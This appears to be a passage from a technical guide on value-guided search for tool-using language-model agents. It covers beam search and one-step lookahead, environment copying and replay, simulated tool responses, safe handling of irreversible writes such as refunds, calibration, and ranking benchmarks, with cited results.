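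For text generation, *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds values to the policy's log-probabilities when sampling tokens, but ranks short chunks of text by value alone. In tests on writing positive film reviews and summarising posts, a trained value function worked better than log-ratios for ranking chunks, while log-ratios worked better for steering tokens, at least on the reviews. A tool call is closer to a chunk than to a token, so these results are weak evidence for ranking calls by a trained value alone.

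Scoring by value alone is therefore the better default when the candidates come from the policy. It needs no log-probabilities, does not depend on the length or wording of a call, and avoids counting the policy's preferences twice. A likelihood term is more useful when the candidates come from a fixed list or a different model, because the implausible ones have not yet been filtered out. It can also break near-ties in value, provided β is small enough that the term never overrides a clear difference.

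## Running the search when tool calls may be irreversible

Once a developer has a value function and a score, the search loop is short. Deciding which candidate calls the harness should actually execute is harder, because some calls can't be undone. For example, if the search issues a refund and then drops that branch, the customer still has the money.

### The full algorithm

Let b be the beam width and k the number of candidates per step.

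1. Put the task into a history, and start with a beam that holds only this history.
2. For each unfinished history in the beam, sample k actions from the policy.
3. Reject calls that cannot run, such as those with a missing argument, and sample replacements. Merge equivalent calls from the same history.
4. Gather evidence about each candidate. The harness can execute the call in its own copy of the environment, predict the response with another model, or do neither.
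5. Score each candidate with the value function, using V if there is a real or predicted response and Q if there is only a call.
6. Rank the candidates from all histories together with any trajectories that have already ended, and keep the best b.
7. Execute the kept calls that have not run yet, and append the real responses to their histories. Delete any predicted responses.
8. Repeat from step 2 until every trajectory in the beam has ended or the budget of steps or tool calls runs out.
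9. Return the finished trajectory with the highest value.

Checking and merging candidates takes little time and compute compared with scoring and executing them. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search over websites that checks, for example, whether a button exists and is enabled before accepting a click as a candidate. When the search rejects a candidate, it gives the policy the reason and requests another. It also varies the policy's prompt between candidates, for instance by including more or less of the history, to reduce duplicates.

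A final answer is also an action, so finished trajectories compete with unfinished ones in step 6. This comparison is fair when values are undiscounted, because both scores represent chances of success. A discount makes it unfair by lowering the scores of unfinished trajectories but not finished ones. A developer with a discounted value function should keep finished trajectories on a separate list.

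Stopping as soon as a finished trajectory has the top score saves calls, but an unfinished trajectory's score can still rise, as it does when the agent opens the refund policy and finds the fee.

### Counting the calls

With a beam width of four, four candidates per step and ten steps of one tool call each, the search generates 148 candidates. The first round starts from a single history, so it has four candidates, and the other nine rounds have sixteen each (4 + 9 × 16 = 148). The table assumes that no candidates merge.

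| Method | Actions sampled | Value calls | Real tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One-step lookahead, 4 candidates | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Beam search, scoring before execution | 148 | 148 | 40 |
| Beam search, scoring after execution | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| Best-of-16 | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Best-of-16 is the natural comparison for this beam search because it samples about as many actions. It needs far fewer value calls because it scores only finished trajectories, but it executes four times as many tool calls as a beam search that scores before execution. Predicting tool responses would require 148 simulated responses for the beam search, or 40 for one-step lookahead.

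On long tasks, most of the cost of running an agent comes from reading the history, as Zainullina and colleagues point out. Candidates sampled from the same history share that input, so sampling four costs much less than four times as much as sampling one. The policy can also write them in parallel, although the agent has to wait for the longest one and then for the value function.

Better choices can also shorten the run. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sampled four candidates per step on command-line tasks and had a second language model choose one. Their larger agent's average run fell from 69.5 steps to 41.0, so it wrote 2.7 times as many tokens as before instead of four times as many. The second model wrote almost as many tokens as the agent had originally used for the whole task. A trained value function avoids most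 of that extra computation because it outputs a single number.

### Which environments can be copied

Scoring after execution requires an environment whose state can be restored. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if the harness cannot save and reload its state at an arbitrary step and each action changes the state in place. In such an environment, the agent cannot undo an action or branch.

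Any program can copy the history, which is text, but it is harder to copy the files, running processes, database rows and remote accounts that the tool calls act on.

Docker containers are hard to copy fully because Docker can copy a container's files but not the memory of its running programs. An add-on called CRIU saves running programs to disk, but Zainullina and colleagues note that it may not preserve memory that programs share or the channels through which they communicate. They also note that restored programs can receive new identification numbers, which breaks the links between a program and the ones it started. As a result, a test server that an agent left running in the background may be broken in the copy.

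This obstacle has become much smaller since their paper appeared in 2025. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a container system that copies everything inside a running container, including memory, files and internal network connections. The copies share all memory until one of them changes it, so copying time does not depend on how much memory the programs hold. In a chip-design session, copying took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5, and running several copies took 31% to 72% less memory. The system needs no administrator rights and runs on Linux, macOS and Windows.

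Whether scoring after execution is practical for the beam search in the table depends on that difference. Each of the four histories needs four copies of its environment, one of which already exists. The search therefore makes 3 new copies in the first round and 12 in each later round, or 111 in all. Making them one after another would take about 2.7 hours at the old speed and less than two minutes at the new one.

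*DeltaBox* (2026) reduces the delay from saving the environment by doing it while the agent waits for the language model's next reply. It can restore a simple saved process in a few milliseconds, but uses a slower method if other threads or programs were still running. Each saved state also takes up memory. This is less of a problem for beam search than for methods that may return to any earlier state, because beam search can delete every saved state outside the current beam.

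None of these systems can copy anything outside the sandbox. If two copies of an agent each send a refund request for order 4417 to the same live payment service, the shop may pay twice. The same applies to emails, bookings and changes to a customer's account.

A developer can build a test version of the shop and run the search there, but the harness must then carry out the winning trajectory in the real shop. A software task does not need this step, because its result is a set of changed files that the harness can take from the winning copy. With a refund, the real shop may respond differently from the test version. The search may also have chosen a trajectory partly because its tool responses happened to be favourable, and the real shop may not repeat them.

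### Replaying earlier actions

A harness that cannot copy a state can try to rebuild it by starting over and repeating the same actions, which takes more calls as the history gets longer. In the beam search that scores after execution, each of the 12 new copies in round t requires repeating t − 1 calls. Over ten rounds, this adds 540 calls to the original 148.

Replay can also lead to a different state. Zainullina and colleagues name process timing, the clock and outside systems as sources of variation, and web pages can also change between visits. If the history contains a write, meaning a call that changes something, replaying it can also cause harm. For example, repeating a refund may issue a second one.

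Dihan and colleagues make replay safer on websites. Their search looks for the nearest earlier page that it can reopen by URL and that stays the same when refreshed. It opens this page in a second browser tab and repeats only the actions that followed it. Before each action, it compares the page with a saved snapshot and abandons the attempt if they differ. The main tab stays untouched until the replay has succeeded.

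A harness can also save only part of the state. Zainullina and colleagues mention SWE-Search, a search method for software agents that restores only the files in the project folder and still gained from branching. They expect partial restoration to fail where timing or outside systems matter. Saving the files may still be enough for many software tasks.

### Scoring calls before execution

One-step lookahead needs no copies of the environment, because the harness executes only the call with the highest Q. However, the search cannot return to an earlier step.

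There is a simple argument that this cannot hurt on average if the chosen actions are at least as good as the policy's usual ones. Let R be the final reward of a run, h₁ its first history, and T its last step. All values refer to the policy without search. The expected reward changes twice in each step, once when the agent chooses an action and once when the tool responds. Adding up the changes gives

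R − V(h₁) = Σ [ Q(hₜ, aₜ) − V(hₜ) ] + Σ [ V(hₜ₊₁) − Q(hₜ, aₜ) ]

where both sums run over all steps and V after the last step is R itself. The first sum is the total advantage of the chosen actions. The second is the luck in the tool responses, which averages zero whatever the agent chooses, because Q is the average of V over the possible responses. Averaging over many guided runs therefore gives

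expected reward with lookahead = expected reward without it + average total advantage

If the average total advantage is zero or more, lookahead cannot lower the expected reward. Bhandari and colleagues prove the discounted version of this result for an agent that picks one of N sampled actions at each step.

The result holds only for the true advantages. A value function's own scores will nearly always favour the action it picked, so they are not evidence that the condition is met. The average is taken over the histories that the guided agent reaches, which may differ from those in the training data. Because the condition applies only to the average, lookahead can still make some tasks worse.

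Lookahead must also leave the rest of the task unchanged, including the time available for it. Bhandari and colleagues gave every run eight hours. With their smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B, the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 2.0% without selection to 4.4% with eight candidates, because choosing among candidates took time. The agent still solved more tasks overall.

The same paper splits the average advantage into a gain from sampling and a loss from choosing badly:

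sampling gain = E[ highest Q among the candidates ] − V

selection error = E[ highest Q among the candidates − Q of the chosen one ]

Lookahead helps when the average gain exceeds the average error over the histories it visits. In the original refund example, the policy proposes A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and their Q-values are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60. Four samples include B 76% of the time, C but not B 11% of the time, and only A 13% of the time. The highest Q-value among the four samples therefore averages 0.76 × 0.80 + 0.11 × 0.60 + 0.13 × 0.50, or about 0.74. Since V is 0.60, the sampling gain is 0.14.

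A random choice among the four has a selection error of exactly 0.14 and leaves the agent no better or worse off than before. If a value function's only mistake is to prefer A when both A and B are available, it does harm only if it makes this mistake more than about 63% of the time. The margin is wide here because B is much better than the alternatives. It is narrower at steps where all the candidates are nearly equal, but mistakes also do less harm there.

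### Lookahead on software problems

Zainullina and colleagues tested one-step lookahead on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Their policy was a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and their value function was initialized from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The agent chose among four candidate actions at each step.

They compared this with trajectory selection, a form of best-of-N in which the value function scores the last action of each complete run and the agent submits the run with the highest score. They also combined the two by guiding every run with lookahead and then choosing among the finished runs. The table gives success rates in percent on 50 randomly chosen problems. In the last column, the agent restarted, up to ten times, whenever a run ended without a submitted solution.

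| Method | One attempt per run | Repeated until submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no search | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen, lookahead | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, best of 5 runs | 27.2 | 32.3 |
| Qwen, best of 10 runs | 31.3 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, lookahead and best of 5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen, lookahead and best of 10 | 41.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o, no search | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o, lookahead | 27.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o, best of 5 runs | 34.0 | 34.0 |
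| GPT-4o, lookahead and best of 5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

These success rates are from 2025, and current models do far better on software tasks, but the comparison between methods is still useful. For the Qwen agent, a single guided run did about as well as the best of five complete runs while executing only one run's worth of tool calls. For GPT-4o, the guided run scored five to seven points below the best of five. Combining the methods worked better than either alone, so they seem to correct partly different mistakes. Lookahead can steer a run away from a bad step, and trajectory selection can reject a run that still went wrong.

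The Qwen agent solved 40.8% of the problems on the full benchmark with eight candidates per step and a choice among 15 runs, a record for open-weight models at the time. The best earlier system in the researchers' comparison solved 32.0% by choosing among 32 runs, but it used a different policy, so search does not explain the whole difference.

None of the value function's training runs came from GPT-4o, so its results with GPT-4o are one measure of how well it transfers to a new policy. With five runs per problem, always choosing the best run would have solved 33.6% of the problems for the Qwen agent and 46.0% for GPT-4o. Trajectory selection with the value function closed 63% of the gap between an average run and this perfect choice for Qwen, and 50% for GPT-4o. This suggests that changing the policy caused some loss, but not a large one.

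For the Qwen agent without trajectory selection, the standard errors over ten repetitions were about one percentage point. With trajectory selection, the reported errors were 0.13 points or less. These errors cover random variation between runs, not the choice of problems. With only 50 problems, a success rate near 27% could easily be six points higher or lower on another sample. The GPT-4o figures for trajectory selection come from five runs without repetition, and the increase from 34% to 40% is a difference of three problems.

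Trajectory selection and repeated attempts need a fresh environment for each run. Containers make this easy, but it is impossible with a customer's real account, where five complete runs could issue five refunds. Bhandari and colleagues make the same point about agents that work directly on a user's computer. Of the methods in the table, only plain lookahead with one attempt would work there.

### Predicting the tool's response

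A search can also predict the tool's response and score the history with that prediction added, as Zhou and colleagues do for the web-research agents that Seer guides.

Seer's simulator is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained on 0.7 million real pairs of calls and responses. It receives the name of the tool, the arguments and a short instruction, and writes the response. The training loss is

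L = −Σ ln W(oᵢ | c, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

where c is the call, oᵢ is the i-th token of the real response, and W is the probability the simulator gives to that token. Failed runs are as useful as successful ones for this purpose, because a search result is real whether or not the agent later answers correctly.

At each step, the policy proposes up to k actions, and the simulator writes a response to each call. The value function, trained on discounted final outcomes, scores the resulting histories. A tree search then decides which action to commit. It repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

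mean value + c · P · √(N + 1) / (1 + n)

where n counts earlier visits to the branch, N counts visits to its parent, P is 1 divided by the number of candidates, and c controls how much the search favours branches it has rarely visited. After a fixed number of visits, Seer executes the action with the most visits. It then deletes all the imagined responses, so only real ones enter the agent's history.

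The experiments capped the tree at a depth of one. With enough visits, the most visited action is then the one with the highest value, so Seer as tested is one-step lookahead with predicted responses. A final answer has an empty response, and the value function scores it alongside the other candidates, so the value function also determines when the agent stops.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GAIA, the benchmark of tool-use questions. The voting column shows how often the most common answer from four complete runs is correct.

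| Agent | One run | Vote over four runs | Seer, 4 candidates | Seer, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.6 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.3 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.3 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 64.1 | 75.7 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 67.0 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.9 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 72.8 |

The small agents gained most, and all the agents used the same simulator and value function without retraining. Across five benchmarks, using 32 candidates gave better results than a single run in 26 of 30 comparisons for the six smaller agents, including two Gemma models, and in all ten for the two largest. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a test of 103 questions, so the standard error is about five points for scores near 50%. Differences of a few points between columns therefore mean little, but the two smallest agents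 gained far more than that.

On a set of hard web-research questions, Seer made about as many real tool calls as a single run, while four complete runs made many more. In one example, an agent had to compare the number of layers in two language models. Seer answered correctly after two searches. The unguided agent also found both numbers early, but kept checking and made eleven calls before giving the same answer. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show the typical reduction in calls.

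Making fewer real tool calls requires more computation. A ten-step run with 32 candidates per step makes only ten real tool calls but needs up to 320 simulated responses and 320 value calls. Zhou and colleagues did not measure time or energy use on real devices. The extra computation is worthwhile when tool calls are expensive, slow or irreversible, and much less so when they are free.

### Errors in simulated responses

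In the earlier comparison, the search was less accurate with predicted responses than with real ones. Averaged over all eight agents, GAIA accuracy was 41.9% for a single run, 47.8% when the value function scored bare calls, 50.6% with predicted responses and 53.9% with real ones. Predicted responses therefore gave nearly three quarters of the improvement over a single run that real ones gave. Bare calls, which the value function had not trained on, gave about half.

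Some of the predictions were exact. When the simulator was given a link to an astronomy article and told to find a NASA award number, it produced the correct one, 80GSFC21M0002. The number was not in the call, so the simulator must have memorised it during training. It could not do the same for a page that was not in its training data, such as a small shop's refund policy.

An invented response can still be useful. If the simulator generates a policy page with a 15% fee when the real fee is 10%, the value function may correctly rate reading the page as helpful. Seer then reads the real page, and the real fee replaces the invented one. Prediction is riskier when the choice depends on a detail. In another example, the agent had to find out which stanza of a poem was indented. The simulator added indentation that was missing from the real tool response, so the tool wrongly appeared able to answer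 the question.

Seer's simulator does not take the agent's history as input. This works for web searches, whose results barely depend on what the agent did before. It would work less well for a shop's tools, because looking up an order returns a different result after a refund. A simulator for tools that change data needs the earlier calls as input.

Errors also accumulate if the search imagines several steps in a row. If each predicted response is good enough 90% of the time, three in succession are all good enough only 73% of the time. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, give a formal bound in which the loss from prediction errors grows with

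δ / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the error in a single predicted step and γ is the discount. At γ = 0.95, the bound multiplies each unit of error by 400. They offer this as motivation for their design and not as a guarantee, and a worst-case bound of this kind is usually very pessimistic.

Their own agent does look several steps ahead in text games. To keep its predictions accurate, it writes down short facts after each game, such as the position of a hole in the ice, and uses them in later simulations. With four actions per step and a depth of three, it simulates up to 84 steps (4 + 16 + 64) before each real one. Games with fixed rules suit this method because a fact learned in one attempt remains true in the next.

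A simulator can also predict whether a call will work instead of what it will return. In *Lookahead-R*, Wu, Guo and Li (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict an API's reply, including error messages such as a missing argument, along with the risk of failure and a rough waiting time. They used it to choose tools from a large catalogue without calling them. On the hardest part of their benchmark, it achieved a ranking quality of 91.4%, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier method. The gain is small, and they did not measure whether agents completed more tasks. Still, error messages follow a tool's written specification, so they should be easier to predict than the contents of a page.

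### Branching on reads and scoring before writes

Most agents use a mixture of tools. Reads, such as looking up an order, leave the environment as it was, so a search can execute them in several branches even on a live account. Writes, such as issuing a refund, need more care. A developer can combine branching with one-step lookahead in four rules:

1. Label every tool as a read or a write before the search starts, and treat doubtful cases as writes.
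2. Execute reads freely in any branch that the beam keeps.
3. Do not execute a write during the search. Estimate its Q and put it on a waiting list.
4. When a waiting write scores higher than every available read, execute it once, drop all other branches, and start a new search from the resulting history.

For order 4417, the policy first proposes issuing the refund (A), reading the refund policy (B) and searching again by name (C), with Q-values of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60. The harness puts A on the waiting list and executes B and C against the real shop, since neither changes anything. The refund policy page shows a 10% fee, and in B's branch the policy proposes a refund minus the fee, which scores 0.95, and a full refund, which scores 0.30. In C's branch, the best candidate is still to read the refund policy, at about 0.80.

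The refund minus the fee now has the highest score, so the harness issues it. The search then drops the other branch, because its state still shows the order as unrefunded. The next search starts from the payment confirmation, and its main task is to write to the customer. The shop has received two harmless extra requests and one correct refund.

The scores of reads and writes can be compared directly, because the Q-value of a read already includes the value of better writes that may follow it. However, Q-values are usually estimated for the policy running without search. An agent guided by search makes better use of what it reads, so the estimate for a read is probably a little low. Requiring a write to outscore the best read by a margin, such as 0.05, corrects for this. A developer can also set a minimum score for writes and pass the case to a person when no write reaches it.

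WebOperator follows a similar rule on websites, where it must infer which actions are writes. It treats most button clicks and the Enter key as possible writes, except for buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". After an action, it checks the browser's network requests, because requests to change data normally use different commands from requests to read it. Once it detects a write, it discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new starting point. With GPT-4o, the whole system completed 54.6% of the tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. This figure does not show how much the handling of writes contributed.

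The harness has to identify writes before running them, because detecting a refund afterwards is too late. If the agent has a fixed list of tools, the developer can label each one by hand as a read or a write. A read may still cost money, use up a daily quota or mark a message as seen. Some writes have a preview mode, which the search can treat as a read. Many payment services accept a unique code with each request and ignore repeats of the same code, which protects against a double refund when the harness retries after a timeout.

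### Choosing what to execute

The table lists the options by what the environment allows. The last column gives the number of real tool calls for ten steps with four candidates per step, and a beam width of four where the method uses a beam.

| Situation | What to execute | Search method | Real tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is in a sandbox that copies quickly | Every candidate, each in its own copy | Beam search ranked by V | 148 |
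| Copies are possible, but copying or tool calls are expensive | Only the candidates the beam keeps | Beam search ranked by Q | 40 |
| No copying midway, but fresh starts are easy | One call per step in each of several runs | One-step lookahead, then the best finished run | 10 per run |
| Live system with mostly cheap reads | Reads in every kept branch, writes one at a time | Beam search over reads, lookahead for writes | Up to 40 |
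| Live system with costly calls and many recorded responses | One call per step | One-step lookahead with predicted responses | 10 |
| Live system with costly calls and few recorded responses | One call per step | One-step lookahead ranked by Q | 10 |

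## Matching the search width to the value function's accuracy

Value-guided beam search continues from the actions its value function ranks highest. Widening the search makes it more likely to find a good action, but also more likely to find a bad one that the function scores too highly. The right width therefore depends on how well the function ranks actions, which a developer can measure before the search calls a live tool.

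### Ranking actions from the same history

A value function can do very well on common measures of accuracy and still be useless in a search. Suppose the policy succeeds on 90% of attempts at the easy half of the tasks and 10% of attempts at the hard half. A value function that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones scores every action 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones. These scores match the true success rates exactly. The function also ranks a random successful run above a random failed one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But it gives every candidate action in a given history the same score, so using it to choose among them is no better than choosing at random.

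A critic can have high explained variance and still be poor at choosing between next steps. *VinePPO* (2024) reports an example from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning. The critic's explained variance, a standard measure of quality with a maximum of 1, was between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same unfinished solution and measured the value of each with 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic picked the best of the five at a rate near chance. Averaging a few fresh continuations from each step picked it far more reliably. The critic was learning alongside a changing policy, so a value function trained for search may do better, but high explained variance is not evidence that it will.

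In a restorable environment, a developer can test the ranking with the same kind of data as for tuning β, namely each candidate's score and its success rate over several runs. The histories should include early, middle and late steps. Averaged over histories, the benefit of following the scores is the selection gain:

selection gain = E[ success rate of the top-scored candidate − average success rate of the candidates ]

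If duplicates count each time the policy proposes them, this estimates the average advantage of the chosen action. One-step lookahead is safe only if that average is not negative.

For a fixed number of runs, testing many histories is usually better than measuring each candidate precisely. With four candidates per history, 3,200 runs allow 16 runs per candidate at 50 histories or 4 runs per candidate at 200. The second plan typically gives a more precise average, but it is a poor way to identify the best candidate, because the one with the highest measured success rate often doesn't have the highest true rate. Measures such as "picked the best action" therefore need many more runs per candidate than the selection gain does.

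If the environment can't be restored to an earlier state, a developer can test the scores with fresh runs. At one random step in each run, the harness samples and scores several candidates but executes one at random, and the policy then finishes the task alone. If the scores are useful, runs in which the random pick was the top-scored candidate succeed more often than the rest. Each run yields only one outcome, so the test needs many runs. Even with 1,000 runs and four candidates, the standard error of the difference in success rate is about 3.7 percentage points.

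### Calibration at each depth

A value function is calibrated if its scores match observed success rates, so that about 70% of the histories it scores at 0.70 lead to success. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-N and beam search give the same results if the true probabilities are transformed in any way that preserves their order. Calibration matters when the search uses the score as a probability, for instance to set a threshold for dropping trajectories or to decide how many candidates to sample.

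Two measures are common. For scores p and outcomes y, which are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the scores into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | average score in bin b − success rate in bin b |

where n_b is the number of scores in bin b. A perfectly calibrated function has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is usually above zero because outcomes are uncertain. An ECE of zero is also possible for a function that gives every history the overall success rate, so calibration cannot replace the ranking test.

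For an agent, the check should cover early and late steps separately. Complete runs on held-out tasks are enough, because each run's outcome labels every history along it. Suppose scores from the ninth step onwards average 0.70, but only 45% of those runs succeed. A beam search would then tend to keep these unfinished trajectories over finished ones correctly scored at 0.60. An average over all depths could hide the problem, since most histories come from earlier steps.

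Published critics differ in how their accuracy changes over a run. *VinePPO* reports that its critic became less accurate later in a solution, and suggests that this is because early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied. The value function of Zainullina and colleagues got better at separating successful from failed runs as the runs progressed and more evidence arrived. Tool responses may explain part of this difference, since a software agent can read test results while a model writing a proof gets no new information.

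Park and colleagues measured calibration on mathematics by running many continuations from each unfinished solution. Two widely used process reward models overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker policies and harder problems. This is expected because the chance of success depends on the policy, which is not an input to the reward model. To correct the scores, they replaced the model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the chance of success. The 10% quantile, for example, is a cautious estimate that the true chance of success should exceed in about 90% of cases.

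They use the cautious estimate to set the width. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. With K trajectories in the beam, each needs about N / K candidates. For C = 0.95, a p of 0.5 requires 5 continuations and a p of 0.2 requires 14. If a value function reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.2, the search stops at 5 and has only a 67% chance of including a success.

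On mathematical problems, this adaptive width saved computation without reducing accuracy. But the formula assumes that the search can recognise a success when it finds one. It also assigns the most candidates to the hardest problems, where scores are usually least reliable. Better calibration does not remove that difficulty. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) tested another correction in *Distributional Process Reward Models* and found that it substantially improved calibration for reward models whose ranking was already reliable.

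### A ranking benchmark for tool calls

Developers who cannot run continuations can start with a public test, *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). It has 984 cases drawn from four tool-use benchmarks: ToolTalk, GTA, BFCL and ToolSandbox. Each case contains a history, descriptions of the available tools, a correct action and a plausible but wrong alternative. The value function has to pick the correct action, so guessing scores 50%.

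The cases come from offline and online sampling. In offline sampling, a model reads the start of a known correct trajectory and proposes the next action. If the proposal differs from the correct action, the two form a pair. In online sampling, an agent attempts the whole task, and another language model finds the first mistake in each failed run and writes a correction. The online cases include histories that an agent reached on its own.

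Either method can mislabel a valid action as wrong, so three language models voted on every pair. The researchers kept the pairs that all three approved, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. On a random sample of 100 pairs, the models' verdicts matched human judgments 96% of the time.

In one BFCL case, the user wants to copy files into a backup folder. The correct action is to change folders first, while the wrong one passes file paths to a copy tool that works only within the current folder. The wrong action matches what the user wants, so a scorer can reject it only by accounting for the tool's rules.

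The researchers tested 17 models, including three versions of their own ToolPRM built on Qwen3-4B. ToolPRM-Base learned only to name the better action, ToolPRM-CoT learned to write out its reasoning first, and ToolPRM-GRPO was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice. The table gives the accuracy of ten of the models in percent.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
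|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.3 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Llemma-7B, a reward model for mathematics | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
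| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Reward models for mathematics and web browsing did about as well as guessing, with averages between 49% and 53%, so they are unlikely to work on tool calls without further training.

ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average, but its lead comes from BFCL, which supplied some of its training data. On the other three benchmarks, it averages 76%, compared with about 85% for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those two models also score below 50% on BFCL, which is puzzling because they had voted on whether the correct actions in the benchmark were better. Until someone explains this, the BFCL column is weak evidence about general models.

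GTA and ToolTalk supplied no training data, so they show how well the training transfers to new tools. On these two benchmarks, average accuracy was a fifth lower for ToolPRM-Base than for the untrained Qwen3-4B, 14% lower for ToolPRM-CoT, and 22% higher for ToolPRM-GRPO. Training a value function on one set of tools can evidently make it worse at judging another set, so the ranking test should use the tools the agent will have.

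The researchers also used several of the models to choose among eight samples on GTA and BFCL. Models with higher benchmark accuracy improved the agent more, and those below 50% often made it worse. The benchmark is therefore a useful first filter, but it is easier than the choice a search has to make, because it pairs a correct action with a clear mistake, while a search may have to rank eight reasonable calls. ToolPRM also takes two actions as input and outputs which is better, so it does not produce a score that a beam search could compare across histories.

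### The 90% threshold

Chen, White and colleagues (2024) estimated how accurate a scorer must be before tree search is worthwhile in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* They used a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model to write database queries and short programs for math problems. They compared a tree search with best-of-N, which they call re-ranking, and also tested repeated correction of a single program.

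To control accuracy, the experiment used a simulated scorer that knew each program's true score s and returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. If a right program has a true score of 1 and a wrong one 0, this scorer ranks the pair correctly with probability τ, counting a tie as half correct. At τ = 0.8 and below, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At τ = 0.9, its results rose sharply and began to overtake theirs. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

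The threshold is probably this high partly because a tree search scores many programs. At τ = 0.9, the chance that at least one wrong program gets a high score is 19% with two wrong programs, 34% with four and 57% with eight. When this happens, the search commits to the branch with the false high score.

Real scorers fell short of the threshold at first. CodeLlama-13B ranked 58% of the pairs correctly on Spider, a set of database questions, and 49% on the harder Bird set. Rejecting programs that did not run and giving the scorer the results of those that did raised these figures to 84% and 80%. Fine-tuning the scorer as well raised its accuracy on Spider to 88.5%. With this scorer, re-ranking answered 70.3% of the questions correctly and tree search answered 67.5%. With a perfect scorer, tree search did better than re-ranking, answering 76.2% correctly compared with 71.0%.

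The 90% figure is not a general rule, because it depends on a particular search and an older model. The simulated errors were also random, while a real value function tends to repeat the same mistake on similar actions. The figure is the accuracy needed to beat re-ranking, which itself uses the scorer. On the database questions, all three methods needed about 80% accuracy just to beat a single program written without any selection. The best scorer in *ToolPRMBench* reached 79%, although the benchmark's pairs come from other tasks.

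Later evidence also suggests that tree search can still be the better choice when the value function is weak. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) replaced a specialised reward model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that judged its own steps. All the methods scored substantially lower, but the paper's proposed tree search, which limits how often it explores similar beginnings, still had the highest average and came first on three of four tasks. Developers should therefore compare methods at their value function's actual accuracy instead of waiting for it to reach 90%.

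### Overestimation by selection

As with the maximum in Self-Taught Lookahead's training targets, the top score among several candidates is likely to be too high. If the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner is overrated by these amounts on average:

| Candidates | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
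| 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.21 |

When the candidates are equally good, overestimation doesn't make the choice worse. It only makes the task look more promising than it is. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking of eight candidates appears 0.20 better than average but is actually about 0.10 better. Adding candidates still helps, but half of the apparent gain is estimation error.

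Wider search becomes harmful when the value function is less accurate for some kinds of action than for others. Suppose half of the candidates are familiar calls with a true value of 0.70, which the value function scores exactly. The other half are unusual calls with a true value of 0.50, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The search picks an unusual call 9% of the time with two candidates, 32% with eight, and 53% with sixteen. The average true value of the chosen call falls from 0.68 to 0.64 and then to 0.59. Choosing at random would average 0.60, slightly better than using the value function with sixteen candidates.

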